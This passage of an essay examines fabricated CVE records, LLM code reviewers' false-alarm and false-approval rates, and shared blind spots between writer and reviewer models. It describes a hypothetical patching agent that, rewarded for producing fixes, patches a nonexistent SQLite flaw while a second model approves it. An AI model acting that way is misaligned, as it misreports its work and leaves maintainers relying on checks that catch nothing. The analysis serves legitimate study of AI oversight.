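The causes matter more than the rates for the argument about training data. Two of the three habits begin with the report, which mixes speculation with observation or leaves out a fact such as whether outsiders can reach the faulty function. A cleaner corpus would not supply that fact. Still, fine-tuning on several thousand real reports did raise a small Qwen model's score from 37% to as much as 56%, though the higher figure overstates the gain because the researchers chose the settings on the test itself. Training on inflated scores would presumably push a model the other way, but they did not try it.

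### What AI code reviewers miss

Results for code review depend heavily on the kind of bug. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes RTLReview-Bench, in which twelve current models reviewed pairs of chip designs, one correct and one buggy, with simulations to confirm which was which. All but one model missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but the models also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

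Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes contain a bug and a reviewer catches 48 of them. If it also rejects 2% of the sound changes, it raises 19 false alarms, and 72% of its rejections are right. If it rejects 59% of them, it raises about 560 false alarms, and only 8% of its rejections are right. A maintainer who received the second set of reviews would soon stop reading them and miss the 48 real bugs too.

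*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) found the opposite weakness. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 55 plausible but incorrect patches for Django, a widely used web framework. At a higher effort setting, the models accepted fewer of these patches and named the actual defect more often. Even so, the paper reports rates of "false success" (approval of a patch that doesn't work) between 45% and 78% for every model.

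The difference probably arises because the Django patches were chosen for looking correct, while ordinary bugs were not. Slop is more like the Django patches. The paper also notes that the models may have seen the correct Django fixes in training, and that only tests on new, private code would show how much of their performance comes from memory.

### Errors that writer and checker share

The third step assumes both that reviewers are weak and that they make the same mistakes as the writer. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) sets out the reasoning. A reviewer with no separate statement of what the code should do can only compare the code with itself. If the writer and the reviewer come from the same model family, they share a design, a training corpus and a reward signal, so together they would miss nearly as much as either one alone.

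The table below shows the size of the effect if each reviewer misses 20% of flaws. In the middle column, the reviewers' misses are independent. In the last column, half of each reviewer's misses are flaws that every reviewer misses, and the rest are independent.

| Number of AI reviewers | Flaws all of them miss, independent | Flaws all of them miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
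| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 10.0% |

When reviewers share a blind spot, the second reviewer helps a fair amount, but the next six add almost nothing. At the extreme, a reviewer that approves whatever the writer produces filters nothing, because it gives every output the same score. This is the uniform-score case in the self-check theorem.

It is still unclear how much the errors of real models overlap, and the evidence is mixed. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) sorted 86,726 faulty programs from seven models by the cause of the fault and found that the causes varied strongly between models, which counts against fully shared errors. However, the collection contains only programs that failed to compile or crashed, and people notice those errors anyway.

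As evidence that models share errors, Feng and colleagues cite a test by Jafarikhah and colleagues, in which six families of models scored more than 31,000 CVE records and tended to get the same ones wrong. Jafarikhah and colleagues blamed vague descriptions. If they are right, the models made the same mistakes because they lacked the same facts, and the training corpus contributed little.

*Broken by Default* is the best evidence against the usual claim that a model that learns to write insecure code will also fail to spot it in review. The models in the study kept leaving an overflow check out of their C code, probably a habit learned from the web, but recognised most of the resulting flaws when they reviewed that code. A model can therefore learn a bad habit from its training data and still know that the habit is bad. Oversight that relied on these models would miss the remaining fifth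 of the flaws.

Direct tests of shared blind spots are hard to run. The study of AI reviews on GitHub cannot measure them because it lacks the models' identities and a list of the true defects. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software and compared reviewers from the writer's own model family with reviewers from other developers. By its own account, that design cannot separate a reviewer's independence from its ability. In addition, 92% of the findings from one run of the same-model reviews appear word for word inside the script that saved them, so they may not be genuine model output.

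Slop creates a shared error only if the same falsehood reaches several companies' corpora. A fabricated record that stays in the CVE catalogue might do so, since security corpora routinely include the catalogue and many sites copy it, but a chatbot's invention on one obscure blog probably won't. This is the strongest version of the third step, and it covers a fairly small set of false records, mostly about neglected software, that nobody has disputed yet.

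The fourth step then follows unless someone uses an outside check, such as running the exploit, which would show that both models are wrong even though they agree.

### A false record in the hands of a patching agent

A false record can cause trouble even if no model is trained on it. Suppose a company's product contains SQLite 3.41.0. A scanner matches that version to CVE-2026-51302, one of the fabricated records, which has a score of 9.8. The scanner then opens a ticket and assigns it to an AI agent that repairs vulnerabilities.

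The advisory attributes the reported vulnerability to a function that SQLite 3.41.0 does not have. A careful agent would search for the function, fail to find it, run the proof of concept, see an ordinary query result and close the ticket. An agent whose instructions reward producing a fix might instead add a check to a function with a similar name, or change how SQLite recycles register numbers, which the advisory wrongly describes as freeing memory. It could also upgrade SQLite, which might be a good idea for unrelated reasons or might break the product.

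The existing tests would probably pass in each case, since nobody writes tests for a flaw that doesn't exist. A second model reviewing the patch would likely read the same false record to find out what the patch is for. Both models would then share an error that neither learned in training, and the reviewer would approve the patch because it matches the record, which has replaced the specification. Ding and colleagues describe a further failure, in which an agent runs a real tool but misreads the output, so its analysis looks verified when it isn't.

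Berger presents the misled agent as a risk but gives no example of one. He also lists warning signs, most of them easy to check automatically: the software's own security page doesn't mention the flaw, the record links to no code change, the product fields are empty or contradict the text, and the cited functions or lines don't exist. An agent that checked for these four signs first would have rejected all six SQLite records he examined.

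A bad record mostly stops affecting live lookups once the catalogue rejects it and the tools refresh their copies. If the record enters training data, its effect begins only months later, when a new model comes out, and continues after the rejection.

The two could reinforce each other if a model trained on a false record were less likely to treat it as suspect later. This is a guess, but it can be tested.

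### What current models get right

The July episode also provides evidence against the worry, because SUSE told Hipp that Claude recognised many of the false SQLite records as fabricated. The records were only days old, so Claude can't have learned in training that they were false and must have worked it out from the advisories, the source code or both. Contamination is supposed to erode this kind of judgement. The evidence is second-hand, however, and SUSE's message doesn't include how many genuine records Claude would also have called fabricated.

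Models also find many real flaws. By August 2026, an AI-assisted project run by the security company Trail of Bits had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 open-source codebases. That total includes reports that the projects closed as invalid. Two-thirds of the reported bugs (1,357) had been confirmed, and projects had merged 466 fixes. Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025 (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*).

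Microsoft's scanner, codenamed MDASH, did even better on a small test. The company ran it on a driver that it uses in job interviews and has never released, so no model could have trained on the code. According to iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs*, the scanner found all 21 planted flaws and raised no false alarms. More than 100 specialised agents, running on several models, debate each suspected bug and try to prove that an attacker could exploit it. Using several models and requiring proof are both sensible ways to reduce shared errors. Microsoft has not published a false-positive rate for ordinary code.

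A pilot on open-source projects gives some idea of results outside the test. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) reports that GitHub and Microsoft used MDASH to produce thousands of raw findings and reduced them to 99 checked reports for six projects. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft security model scanned the code, GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and worked out a fix before anyone wrote to the maintainers. By 15 November the projects had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and shipped 14 of the fixes in releases.

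If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one finding in twenty became a report. Many of the others may have been duplicates, so this is not an error rate, but somebody still had to do a lot of sorting. The manual checks took about two days per project, or twelve days in all. That is roughly one hour of work per report if one researcher did the checks, or seven hours if all seven did.

The 99 reports were good because people reproduced every flaw. This check would have kept them accurate even if the model had been somewhat worse, so leaving out the seven researchers would remove that protection.

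Together, these successes make it very unlikely that contamination has already done large damage to models' security skills. The machine-written share of the web rose every year from 2023 to 2026, and over the same years models went from inventing curl bugs to finding real ones. The successes don't rule out a smaller loss hidden by the general improvement, especially in knowledge that no compiler or exploit can test.

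### The people behind the checks

The human checks have weakened for reasons that have little to do with what models learn. NIST's analysts fell behind on vulnerability records in early 2024 and never caught up. The backlog passed 27,000 by the end of 2025, The Next Web reports, and a federal watchdog said the agency had wasted money failing to clear it. In April 2026 Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

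NIST's analysts completed nearly 42,000 vulnerability records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's new records had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Even at its 2025 pace, NIST could analyse only about four in ten of them. It has moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, except for flaws that attackers already use, which it had always handled first.

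NIST also used to reanalyse a record whenever somebody modified it, but now does so only if it learns that the change affects its own analysis. A record can therefore be corrected while the NVD's older product data stay unchanged. Anyone can email NIST to request a new analysis, but this helps only if someone cares enough about the record to ask.

A good human check can still be quick. On the morning of 28 July, Nair (2026) opened the ticket *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite* for one of the false SQLite flaws in Fedora, a version of Linux that Red Hat sponsors. Less than five hours later, the package's maintainer, Petr Khartskhaev, closed it as "completely bogus". He had found that the cited lines matched only the newest SQLite code, that the function returned straight after each memory release, and that the supplied test did nothing. He closed the ticket a day before Hipp's first post and two days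 before JFrog's analysis.

His finding didn't spread far. On 30 July, Red Hat's page still gave another record from the same GitHub repository a severity of 7.6. The catalogue has no quick way to tell everyone who copied a record that a maintainer has called it "bogus", so each recipient has to discover that for themselves.

Projects can gain some control by becoming numbering authorities for their own software, as curl has. When commenters on the SQLite forum suggested this to Hipp, he answered that it was "a lot of process" and that he had enough already. SQLite at least has full-time developers. In Zorz's account of an article for the Association for Computing Machinery, six experts point out that open source funding is uneven. The Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4 million. GitHub's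 *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* describes a fund that gave a little over $500,000 to 50 projects, about $10,000 each.

Maintainers' time is the tighter limit. An ImageMagick maintainer in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot said that it used to take 30 to 60 minutes just to read and understand a security report. A Netty maintainer said that the bottleneck was no longer finding flaws but fixing them. Time spent on false reports also leaves maintainers less time to write advisories that explain root causes and comments that explain why some alarming behaviour is intended. Both people and models learn from this writing.

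Nobody seems to have measured whether experts are writing less, but part of the loss is already visible in the NVD. Its analysts add expert classifications and product lists to public vulnerability records, but they now do so for a shrinking share of new ones. A developer who builds a security corpus from the 2026 catalogue will get more unreviewed claims and fewer reviewed ones than in earlier years, even if every claim is true. When a project fixes a flaw without announcing it, the only expert account may be a terse note on the code change.

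The worry about oversight seems better founded than the worry that models will learn falsehoods from each other's output. It assumes nothing about how training works, only that there are too few reviewers to read claims as fast as they arrive.

### Tests that would reveal a decline

Standard benchmarks are poor at detecting a decline because old questions leak into training data and some security tests treat the catalogue's entries as the right answers. Better tests would use flaws that were not in the model's training data. If two successive models both finished training before October 2026, researchers could give them the same flaws from November, along with the source code, and ask for the cause, affected versions and severity of each. The flaws should be the same for both models because one month's vulnerabilities can be harder than another's. To test bug finding, researchers could use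 unreleased code with planted flaws, such as Microsoft's interview driver.

Researchers could also test whether a model recognizes invented flaws. They could take real advisories, change the function or the version so that the claim becomes false, and mix the altered ones with the originals. They would have to count both the fakes a model misses and the real advisories it calls fake, because a model that calls everything fabricated catches every fake. With 200 altered advisories and an error rate around 10%, two models would need to differ by about six percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so detecting a smaller difference would take more advisories. Ding and colleagues have specified two instruments, CVE-Bench and Slop-Score, meant to measure whether generated security claims are correct.

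Studies of shared errors should report how often two reviewers miss the same flaw. If one misses 20% of flaws and the other 25%, both would miss 5% if their errors were independent. If both actually missed 15%, adding the second reviewer would raise the share of flaws caught by only 5 percentage points, instead of the expected 15. Researchers could then compare pairs from the same model family with pairs from different developers, using reviewers of similar ability.

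An evaluation of severity scores should use the signed error, which is the average of the model's score minus the agreed score. This matters because a model that always inflates severity is much more harmful than one that is too high and too low equally often. Scoring each report twice, once as written and once without the reporter's speculation, would show how much of the inflation comes from the wording.

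Separating the effect of reading a false advisory from the effect of training on it takes four conditions. One copy of a model trains on a set of false advisories and another does not, and each answers questions with and without the relevant advisory in its prompt. If only the prompt matters, the two copies will do equally badly with the advisory and equally well without it. If training matters, the first copy will make errors even without the advisory in its prompt, or will keep making them after reading the notice that the advisory was rejected.

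Only a controlled comparison of this kind could show that slop caused a decline, because models released a year apart differ in too many other ways. It would be expensive for a frontier model but cheap for a small one already being adapted for security work. The SQLite forgeries are a convenient place to start because the advisories were public, MITRE has rejected the records, and searching the source code settles many of the relevant questions.
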